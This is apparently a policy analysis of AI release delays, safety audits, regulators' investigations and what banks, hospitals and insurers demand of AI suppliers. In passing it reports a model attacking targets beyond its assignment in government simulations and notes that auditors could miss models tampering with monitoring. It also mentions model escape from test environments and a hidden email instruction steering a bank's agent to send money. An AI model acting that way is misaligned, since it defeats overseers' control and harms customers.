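|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos models | About four months, February to June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from warning to first release | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI's training in September | 11 days | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date | Four Gemini 4 models from Google; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
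| Anthropic's next training run | At least six weeks, November to January | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

Amodei has said that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He made a similar claim about 2022, when Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic held that version back to avoid setting off a race, and lost the lead in the market. Both claims are believable, but he gave no figure for lost sales in either case, and no company has published one.

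Delays did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue. In August 2026, two months after the general release of Mythos, the company was on course for $65 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. That growth was slow by Anthropic's standards, and thezvi thinks the company was struggling against OpenAI. He blames unpopular Claude models, a dispute over data retention and the quality of Astra, and does not list delays among the causes. Delays may still have reduced revenue, since nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned if it had sold Mythos in February.

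Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the November delays. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delays did not alarm investors.

The financial cost was also limited because both companies had other products to sell. OpenAI still had Astra when it gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause on general releases. A small company whose income depended on its next model would find it much harder to survive a four-month wait.

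A developer can also withhold a model from customers while still using it internally. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was more capable than Mythos 5. A company that uses such a model in its own research loses revenue but may not fall far behind its competitors in building the next one. Pausing training or limiting employees' use of a model is a larger concession. By the end of the year Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training, and Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

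### Whether only leaders can wait

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which how far ahead the leading developer is limits how careful it can be. Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits that model well, since the company believed it was several months ahead and waited about four months. Amodei's comments on the November delay also fit. He called six weeks, almost half of a three-month lead, "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

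The other cases fit less well. OpenAI paused training in August, at a time when an analyst thought its releases had fallen behind those of its rivals, and Meta delayed Muse without being the clear leader. So a company can wait a few weeks without being in first place. But these are all very large companies with other income. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because newspapers report it when a market leader holds back a model, while few people ask whether a company further behind released a model late out of caution or because it wasn't ready.

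The delays of 2026 show that developers can postpone releases despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that developers wait as long as they should. Most of the delays with a known length lasted a few weeks, and none lasted more than about four months. GPT-6.1 Astra has no new release date. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. A company that expects these effects has a reason to keep each delay short, even when it is sincere about the danger.

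## Outside audits as a signal to customers

A developer that loses sales to a faster rival while it tests may earn back some of the lost revenue if customers can tell that it is careful. But a bank that tries two models for a month learns which writes better summaries, not which developer searched harder for ways an attacker could use the model to steal the bank's data. Economists call this kind of care hidden quality, because the seller knows more about it than the buyer does.

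Any developer can claim to test thoroughly, so a customer, such as a bank, learns little from the claim alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that careful developers therefore bear higher costs than less cautious ones that make similar claims. An audit, in which an outsider checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, might help the customer tell careful developers from less cautious ones. Careful developers would then have a commercial reason to pay for audits, even if no law required them.

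### When an audit works as a signal

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal hidden quality. Employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but able people find it easier to get through university, so a degree can signal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. An action can also work as a signal if it takes everyone the same effort or money but benefits those of higher quality more.

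*Regulating Product Communication*, an economics paper, points out that information sent through costly channels is not necessarily credible. A careless developer can pay an auditor's fee as easily as a careful one, so the expense alone does not make an audit a credible signal. The audit helps customers tell the two apart only if the careless developer is less likely to pass or has more to lose by giving auditors access.

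### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, they will all do so. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this process "unraveling". Suppose four developers' products are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to buyers, who can't tell them apart and so pay 70 for each. The best developer proves its quality and charges 100. The other three are now worth 60 on average, so the second-best proves its quality too and charges 80. The last two are worth 50 on average, so the third-best does the same and charges 60. Buyers correctly conclude that the only developer that hasn't proved its quality is the worst.

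If AI worked this way, customers could treat a missing audit as a failed one, and governments would not need to require audits. But the argument depends on conditions that many markets don't meet. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of fatty salad dressings did not disclose the fat content. Buyers evidently had not assumed the worst, because sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly once labels became compulsory. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published their quality scores. Cost was not the main reason the others didn't, since some had already reported their scores to the rating body and told it not to publish them.

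An AI developer that doesn't show customers an outside audit isn't necessarily careless. Dranove and Jin explain that when proving quality is costly, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile. Audits are costly, so a developer without one may be average rather than bad. A famous developer may think its reputation makes an audit unnecessary. A lesser-known one could gain more from an audit but may be less able to withstand the delay.

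The argument also depends on sellers knowing the quality of their own products. Developers often don't know how dangerous a new model is until they test it, so when a developer publishes no result, customers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad one or never ran the test. A duty to publish every result can make this worse by discouraging testing. A drug company that must disclose all its findings may run fewer studies of side effects, and an AI developer could likewise avoid tests that might embarrass it.

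Competition can also discourage developers from disclosing how safe their models are. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that competing firms may withhold information about their quality even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price. If two developers both proved that their models were safe, a customer might buy the cheaper one. Disclosure can also frighten customers away from a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to advertise that their brand was less deadly than another, and an AI developer may not want to remind customers that models can help make weapons.

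Finally, buyers have to notice when a developer hasn't published audit results, and they have to care. A hospital and a student writing an essay want different things from a model, and neither may know which audits exist. Safety also has several parts, so a single pass or fail can't describe it. A developer might protect its customers' data well but do little to stop its model from helping terrorists.

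### A market with an imperfect test

An invented example shows how much delay and buyers' expectations matter. Half of developers are careful and half are careless. Buyers pay 100 for a careful developer's product, 40 for a careless developer's and 70 if they can't tell which kind it is. A test costs 15, and 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones pass. A developer that fails can hide the result.

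Suppose only careful developers take the test. Of 100 developers, 45 careful ones pass and sell their products at 100. The other 55 look untested, but five of them are careful developers that failed, so buyers pay about 45 for a product that looks untested.

A careful developer that takes the test has a 90% chance of selling at 100 and a 10% chance of selling at 45. After paying for the test, it earns about 80 on average, compared with 45 if it skips the test. A careless developer that takes the test has only a 20% chance of selling at 100 and would earn about 41 on average, so it does better by skipping the test and selling at 45.

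If testing also delays the release and costs D in lost sales, the careful developer earns 80 − D by testing. It still tests as long as D is below about 34.

If nobody tests, all products sell at 70. If only one careful developer takes the test, its product will sell at 100 if it passes and 70 if it fails, assuming buyers take a pass as proof of care. That developer earns 82 − D on average, which is more than 70 only if D is below 12.

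| Cost of delay (D) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 12 | Careful developers test |
| Between 12 and 34 | Either careful developers test or nobody does |
| Above 34 | Nobody tests |

When D is between 12 and 34, whether careful developers test depends on what buyers expect. Suppose D is 20. If buyers expect careful developers to test, they pay only 45 for an untested product, so careful developers test and earn about 60. If buyers don't expect tests, they pay 70 for an untested product, and no developer gains by being the first to test. Careful developers can therefore test in one market and not in another, even when the developers, tests and customers are identical.

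Going first is even harder if buyers are wary of an unfamiliar test. If they think careless developers are as likely to take the test as careful ones, they will pay only about 89 for a product that passes. The first developer to test then gains only if D is below about 2.

Careful developers may be worse off when testing is customary. With a delay cost of 20, a careful developer earns 60 when careful developers test and 70 when nobody does. It tests because buyers would otherwise suspect it of being careless. Careful developers as a group gain from testing only if the delay cost is less than about 10. The public may still benefit, because careful developers earn more than careless ones when they test, but no more when nobody does. With a delay cost of 20, the difference is about 14, so it is worth spending up to that amount to become careful.

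A developer that delays a release for testing loses fewer customers if its rivals are testing too. A group of large customers that refused to buy untested models could therefore lower the price of those models and, by leading more developers to test, reduce the number of customers each developer loses by delaying.

The test must also be hard for careless developers to pass. In the example without delay, careless developers would start taking the test if more than about 27% of them would pass. Buyers would then have less reason to trust a pass. An auditor that wants repeat business may be tempted to be that lenient.

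### How much an audit would have to uncover

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that buyers would know how far to trust a passed audit. At higher levels, the auditor checks more and relies less on the company's word. The proposal describes its cost estimates as rough.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
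|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
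| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant internal messages, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. It expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

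An audit's level, such as AAL-1 or AAL-2, measures how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an AAL-2 audit could find with confidence that a company's safeguards were very poor. A customer who sees only "AAL-2" in an advertisement might assume the product is safer than one with an AAL-1 audit, so the audit's conclusion matters as much as its level.

The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would assess the whole company, because a favourable result for one product can mislead. A company might run a well-protected public chatbot alongside a riskier internal model, or guard its products well while leaving the models easy to steal. It might also loosen a filter the week after passing an audit.

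Under the proposal, a certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when an important assumption behind it no longer held. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the models automatically. This schedule might reduce delays because auditors could finish much of the work before a new model was ready.

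Cheaper, faster audits make it easier for careful developers to take part, but also for careless ones to try. If passing would bring a developer an extra $20 million in profit, a $1 million audit is worth trying whenever the chance of passing is above 5%, so the fee can't keep careless developers away. An audit works as a signal only if it is rigorous and developers with more to hide are less willing to open their records.

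*Certification Design with Common Values* finds that a regulator can sometimes increase the information on the market by making a certificate less informative, because more sellers then apply for it. The result applies when certification is costly and better products cost more to make. This supports starting with the less rigorous AAL-1 audits, as long as customers understand how little they cover.

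### Access and independence

Higher levels of auditing require companies to show auditors their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site reading rooms, as well as software that lets auditors test a model without seeing its secrets and keeps the tests hidden from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Under the proposal, an auditor would assume the worst if a company refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. An auditor is better placed than a customer to draw this conclusion because it knows exactly what it asked to see. The proposal also includes a public tracker showing each company's auditor and recent audit conclusions, which would make a failed audit harder to hide.

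The independence rules are stricter than current practice. The lead auditor could not own shares in the developer, charge a fee that depended on the result, or rely on one client for a large part of its income. Staff would have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

These rules are hard to apply in a small field. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers of equal size would get 20% of its fees from each. Many of the experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposal would let them help with an audit if they disclosed the shares, but not lead it. It also set a goal of making progress on other ways to pay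 auditors by the end of 2026.

Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report and fix problems before publication. That is good for safety, but a published pass then shows how careful the developer was by the end of the audit, not how careful it was without an auditor watching. The public would usually see a summary that the company published and the auditor confirmed was fair.

### Would audits bring in sales or cheaper insurance?

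*Frontier AI Auditing* argues, mostly by analogy, that developers that passed a shared audit would win more business, especially from governments and regulated industries. The audit would save each customer from investigating every developer itself. It could also help a customer show that it had chosen a supplier responsibly if something later went wrong.

Insurers could use audits too. Some have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't estimate the risk. Audit results could help them price coverage for developers and for businesses that build products on the developers' models. Those businesses might pay less for insurance if they chose an audited model, which would give them another reason to prefer one. Early cyber insurance struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data.

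Brundage and colleagues give no figures showing that audits won AI developers contracts or lowered their insurance premiums. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI, and others for a product-safety company and an AI insurance firm, all of which could gain if audits became common. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the actual behaviour of customers and insurers is better evidence than auditors' predictions.

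Evidence from other markets gives some support to the idea that outside audits can signal quality to customers. In 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee, and makers of good devices used the tests to distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. Dranove and Jin also cite studies that found certified goods sold for more than uncertified ones. Other research suggests that people believe a company's claims more readily when an outsider has checked them.

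Customers often respond weakly to published ratings. When the US government published ratings of its retired employees' health plans, only 0.7% of the retirees chose a different plan as a result, mostly because people rarely switch. Ratings had more effect on people choosing a plan for the first time. If business customers behave similarly, an audit will help a developer more with companies choosing their first AI supplier than with those already tied to another.

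Certified firms could sell more even if certification had not identified the careful ones. TRUSTe issued its privacy seal with little checking, and one study found that websites carrying the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Even an accurate certificate can lead firms to neglect what it doesn't measure. After the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, the homes improved slightly on those measures and got worse on the ones it left out. An AI audit that covered biological weapons thoroughly and data theft lightly might have a similar effect.

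Public information about quality can have a strong effect when it is hard to miss. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, largely because restaurants and people cooking at home improved their hygiene. But those grades were compulsory and came from government inspectors, and diners benefit directly from a clean kitchen. A company that buys an AI model gains much less from safeguards that mainly protect strangers, so it may not pay extra for them, however clearly an audit describes them.

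*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that pressure from customers and insurers may not be enough, because some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling to businesses, and others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. It argues that insurance is best suited to everyday risks from using AI, not to the deeply uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. It therefore also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, and discusses legal requirements.

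### What a false safety claim costs

An audit is only as reliable as the information behind it. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says, including signed statements from managers. An AAL-1 report is therefore of little use unless the company would face serious consequences for lying to the auditor.

Suppose a false claim would earn a developer $20 million and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of being exposed. A penalty would deter the lie only if it exceeded $200 million. At the same odds, the Illinois law's maximum penalty of $3 million per violation would deter only a lie worth less than $300,000. Lost customers, lawsuits and penalties for several violations at once could raise the expected cost of lying. Better detection could also raise it, and legal protection for employees who report false statements would improve detection.

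The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post had reported that the investigation had been going on for months. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the FTC was looking into possible "unfair or deceptive acts" and that its investigations can lead to civil penalties.

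On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards. The agency could therefore compare what each company told customers with what the company knew. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

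*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at the start of October, the FTC had not said whether its investigation had found any violation or what action might follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the White House's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the task force seems more interested in American industry leadership than in regulation. Developers might reasonably doubt that the outcome will be severe. Still, answering the FTC's demands takes staff time, and the documents could support a later case.

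States can bring their own cases. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. Consumer law fits this case well because it concerns harm to the chatbot's own users. It is less clear how that law would apply to a business customer who believed an exaggerated claim about biological weapons, or to a stranger harmed by someone else's use of the model.

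A developer can also mislead customers without saying anything false. Suppose an AAL-1 auditor reports that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The developer then advertises the model as "independently tested and safe". Publishing the audit's scope and limits beside the claim would help customers spot the exaggeration.

Auditors also need to face penalties for poor work. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work, fine them and take away their accreditation. They also worry that auditors, which are far smaller than the developers, will refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued, for example by a developer whose share price fell because of an honest report. They therefore propose limited legal protection for auditors that follow good practice, designed so that someone is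 still liable for harmful mistakes.

Tougher penalties could make developers say less, because the FTC can check a precise claim about safeguards more easily than a general statement that a developer takes safety seriously. If customers don't think less of developers that are vague, stronger enforcement may make safety claims more honest but also less common.

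## What companies, regulated institutions and insurers ask for

A bank or hospital that buys AI has a security team, lawyers and often a regulator, so it can question a supplier far more closely than an individual user. It mostly asks about its own data and legal exposure, and whether the product does what it needs. It rarely asks about the tests for dangerous capabilities that a developer runs before releasing a model.

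### What a hospital checks before it buys

Suppose a hospital wants software to summarise patients' notes. The company selling it built it on a frontier developer's model, so the hospital may never deal with the developer directly.

The hospital's security team will probably start by asking for a SOC 2 report, which an independent accountant writes after checking a supplier's controls against criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. Every report covers security, such as who can get into the systems, and the supplier can add other subjects, such as privacy. The accountant doesn't test whether the model would help a terrorist. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over several months.

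The hospital may also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The developer must show an outside certifier that it has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks and keeps improving its process. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard comes closer to covering pre-release testing, because the certifier can check whether a developer follows its own procedure for assessing a new model. But the developer largely designs that procedure, and the standard sets no minimum testing period and no level of danger at which a release must stop.

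Lawyers then negotiate whether the supplier may train models on patients' records, how long it keeps them, and which subcontractors can see them. The large developers generally promise not to train on business customers' data by default. Some customers want the developer to keep no record of their prompts. That protects patients, but it can weaken a safeguard because the developer has less evidence if someone misuses the model.

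A hospital's lawyers will also want an indemnity, which is the developer's promise to pay if an outsider sues the hospital over the product. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all offered business customers some protection against copyright claims. A developer that has to pay for those claims has a reason to test whether its model reproduces books. A promise to pay the victims of an attack planned with the model would give the developer a similar reason to test whether the model can help plan one, but a hospital has no need to ask for that promise.

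Finally, the hospital tries the product, perhaps on several hundred old notes that its doctors have already summarised. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* describes large companies putting an AI start-up through custom evaluations, outside red-teaming, legal reviews and security sign-offs. The article promotes a company that sells a shortcut through this process, so it may exaggerate the burden.

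By this stage the underlying model is usually on sale. The hospital can refuse the product or ask for changes, but it can't extend the testing the developer did before release.

### Whose losses the buyer cares about

The hospital tests an application, which is the model plus the supplier's instructions, filters and connections to other software. A frontier developer looking for catastrophic risks tests the model itself, because many people will use it for different purposes.

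| What could go wrong | Who is harmed | Who has most reason to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A summary leaves out a patient's allergy | The patient and the hospital | The hospital |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes a bank's agent send money | The bank and its customer | The bank |
| Someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon | Mostly people who never bought the model | The developer or a government |
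| A model escapes from the developer's test environment | Outside companies, possibly before the model has any customers | The developer or a government |

Buyers may gain little from tests for catastrophic risks. As an invented example, suppose an extra month of testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, and a developer's 1,000 business customers would together suffer 2% of that harm. The testing would be worth $1 million a year to the customers, or $1,000 each on average. Even if they all acted together, they would pay no more than a fiftieth of its total value.

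The interests of buyers and the public overlap more when AI agents act on their own. A model that ignores limits in a developer's test might also ignore them in a bank's payment system. A bank considering GPT-6 Astra therefore had its own reason to care that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in some of UK AISI's simulations.

Attackers can also use AI against banks. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can't prevent this by buying from the most careful developer, because the attacker chooses the model. It needs every developer with a capable model to be careful, and its own contracts can't ensure that.

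### What American supervisors expect of banks

Until 2026, the main American guidance on banks' use of models dated from 2011. It dealt with "model risk", the danger of losing money through decisions based on faulty or misused models, such as those that produce credit scores. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

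Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice is for a bank to validate any model it buys, either itself or through an outside party. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. It should normally finish this work before using the model. If it has an urgent business need, it can start using the model earlier, but should then consider limiting that use or monitoring the model more closely.

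The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). If the agencies applied the guidance's principles to frontier models, banks would have a reason to ask developers for detailed test records. In a footnote, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management for anything the guidance doesn't cover. An article in American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves.

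The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. The agencies won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence". It suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments might therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative levels of risk. The lowest covers tools that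 people fully control and that handle no sensitive data, and the highest covers partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously affect customers or finances.

Frontier developers classify models very differently from bank supervisors. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity because of what the model can do, whoever uses it. If a bank's employees used Astra only to draft internal memos, an OCC examiner could reasonably place that use in the lowest category. Classifying models by use suits a supervisor whose job is to protect banks and their customers, but it gives examiners little reason to ask how long OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous capabilities.

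The OCC's framework affects what banks ask of suppliers. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers what a bank can see of the agents a supplier runs, notice of incidents, changes to AI features, and responsibility for errors. The article advises banks to consider contract terms on the use of customers' data, subcontractors, audit rights and liability. Audit rights could in principle extend to a developer's own safety tests, but a bank would have to negotiate for that, and few are large enough customers to insist.

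Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), suggest that contracts set limits on an AI agent that the bank can test. For example, a customer service agent might be allowed to answer questions and book appointments, but not to waive fees or issue refunds. They also expect banks to judge their AI suppliers by what the banks must show examiners. Some of the pressure on banks could therefore reach AI developers without any rule aimed at developers.

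Suppliers can change a model after the sale. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, according to the OCC, one validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with updates or new instructions. Developers can help by giving notice of changes and keeping old versions available while customers test the new one. A cautious bank can then wait without delaying the model's release to everyone else.

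According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards but shows what examiners may look at.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group published AI questions and risk levels for examiners in September. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, a bank that says it uses no AI might still have to produce its lists of software and suppliers, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update. The bank would need to know about that addition before it could ask how the AI was tested.

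The FDIC, which supervises banks, also said it did not want to deter them from using tools that could improve their security or efficiency. In a request for comments described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it asked how examiners could tell unsafe use of new technology from properly controlled experiments.

### European finance and American health care

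The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter because it is binding law. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to assess technology suppliers before signing contracts and to keep a register of those contracts. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the financial company and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier. The company must also have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business. Some large institutions must test their systems with realistic simulated attacks at least every three years, and a supplier may have to take part.

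European supervisors can also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

DORA is meant to keep financial services running. An audit could examine what would happen if a bank's AI supplier went offline for two days, or whether an attacker could reach the bank's data through the model. DORA doesn't require anyone to test whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

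The main rule on suppliers in American health care is HIPAA, a privacy and security law. It requires a hospital that lets a supplier handle identifiable patient data to sign an agreement in which the supplier promises to protect the data and report breaches. If an AI product counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration also regulates its safety and effectiveness for its intended medical use. Using the underlying model to plan a cyberattack falls outside that use.

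### A certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It wants to replace some of the buyer's checks with a single certificate. Insurance Journal (2025) describes its standard, AIUC-1, as a "SOC-2 for AI agents" that draws on existing frameworks and adds requirements that an auditor can check. Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards together create confidence in AI.

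A company seeking a certificate first defines which agent, tools and data the review will cover. It then supplies legal, operational and technical evidence. Testers attack the agent and look for false answers and unsafe actions. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Much of that time may go on paperwork.

LRQA, which sells assessment services, says that certified companies face thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. Quarterly testing suits products that change often. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a company that completes the process gets a certificate, a full audit report and a badge it can use in sales material. Fin is a product of Intercom, which has an interest in presenting the certificate as valuable.

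LRQA names Intercom, UiPath (automation) and ElevenLabs (AI voices) as early adopters. The coding assistant Cursor also has a certificate. These companies mainly sell applications, and most customers of their certified agents will want to know whether an agent leaks data or gives wrong answers.

One of AIUC-1's six principles covers harm to society, so a company must consider whether someone could misuse its agent to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. But assessors test the finished agent with its filters and limits in place. A customer service agent that refuses to discuss anything except refunds could pass, even if the underlying model would be dangerous without those limits.

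The certificate could still influence what frontier developers test before release. A company that must face thousands of attacks every quarter has a reason to choose a model that resists hidden instructions. This should encourage developers to test for such resistance, but not for dangerous knowledge that never comes up in a customer service call.

ElevenLabs also used its certificate to get insurance. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the company said the certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to cover AI-specific risks for the first time. This policy shows that a certificate can help a company get cover, but insurers can learn whether certified agents cause fewer losses only after many companies have held policies for several years.

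Some critics worry about AIUC's role in this process. Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write reports. He compares this with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The strength of that incentive depends on AIUC's own share of the losses, and ElevenLabs' statement suggests that other insurers bear at least some of them.

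Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* presents the standard and the insurance as two separate businesses, and says more than 100 security executives from large companies helped develop the standard. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft gave technical advice. Their involvement makes AIUC-1 more likely to reflect what buyers want, and also explains why it concentrates on buyers' own risks.

### Insurers that exclude AI

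Many insurers are instead moving away from covering AI risks. Most American businesses have general liability insurance, which pays for harms they cause, such as injuring someone, damaging property or defaming a competitor. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for American policies, introduced clauses that exclude losses from generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, insurers had asked for a way to deal with the new risk.

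The clauses are optional, and Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still cover some AI losses. But by July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, according to a lawyer who handles insurance disputes (Carrier Management, 2026). Her firm, Lathrop GPM, reports that some insurers go further with "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if a loss involves AI.

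Insurers are cautious partly because lawsuits are increasing. US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker. The starting number was very small, since ChatGPT launched only in late 2022, and insurers still have few past claims on which to base their prices.

The same thing happened with hacking. The law firm Fenwick says older policies neither clearly covered nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers then excluded them and later sold separate cyber policies. AI cover may develop similarly, with insurers asking more questions as they gain experience.

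Insurance exclusions for AI don't currently reward safety, because they apply equally to all models, however carefully tested. A company that loses its cover may use less AI or ask its supplier for a better indemnity, but it gets no discount for choosing a more careful developer.

Even a discount might be too small to matter. Suppose a company buys $10 million of cover for its AI agent, and a better-tested model would reduce the yearly chance of losing the full amount from 2% to 1.5%. The insurer could cut the yearly premium by about $50,000. If the less tested model saves the company $500,000 more a year in staff time, the company will still choose it.

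### Little demand for outside assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for an independent expert to examine how an organisation built and used an AI system. They tried it on a tool that labelled business documents in a private company and a system that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Each organisation had more than 1,000 employees. They also interviewed six experts, three with experience at large financial companies, two from a car company and one from a non-profit.

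Through this process, the researchers learned that managers at the private company had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the incentives to undergo this kind of assurance "are not currently present". One lawyer at the car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, since internal teams know the business and its systems better. Other participants worried about the time and money involved. Some experts thought companies might be more willing if the process were designed for their industry.

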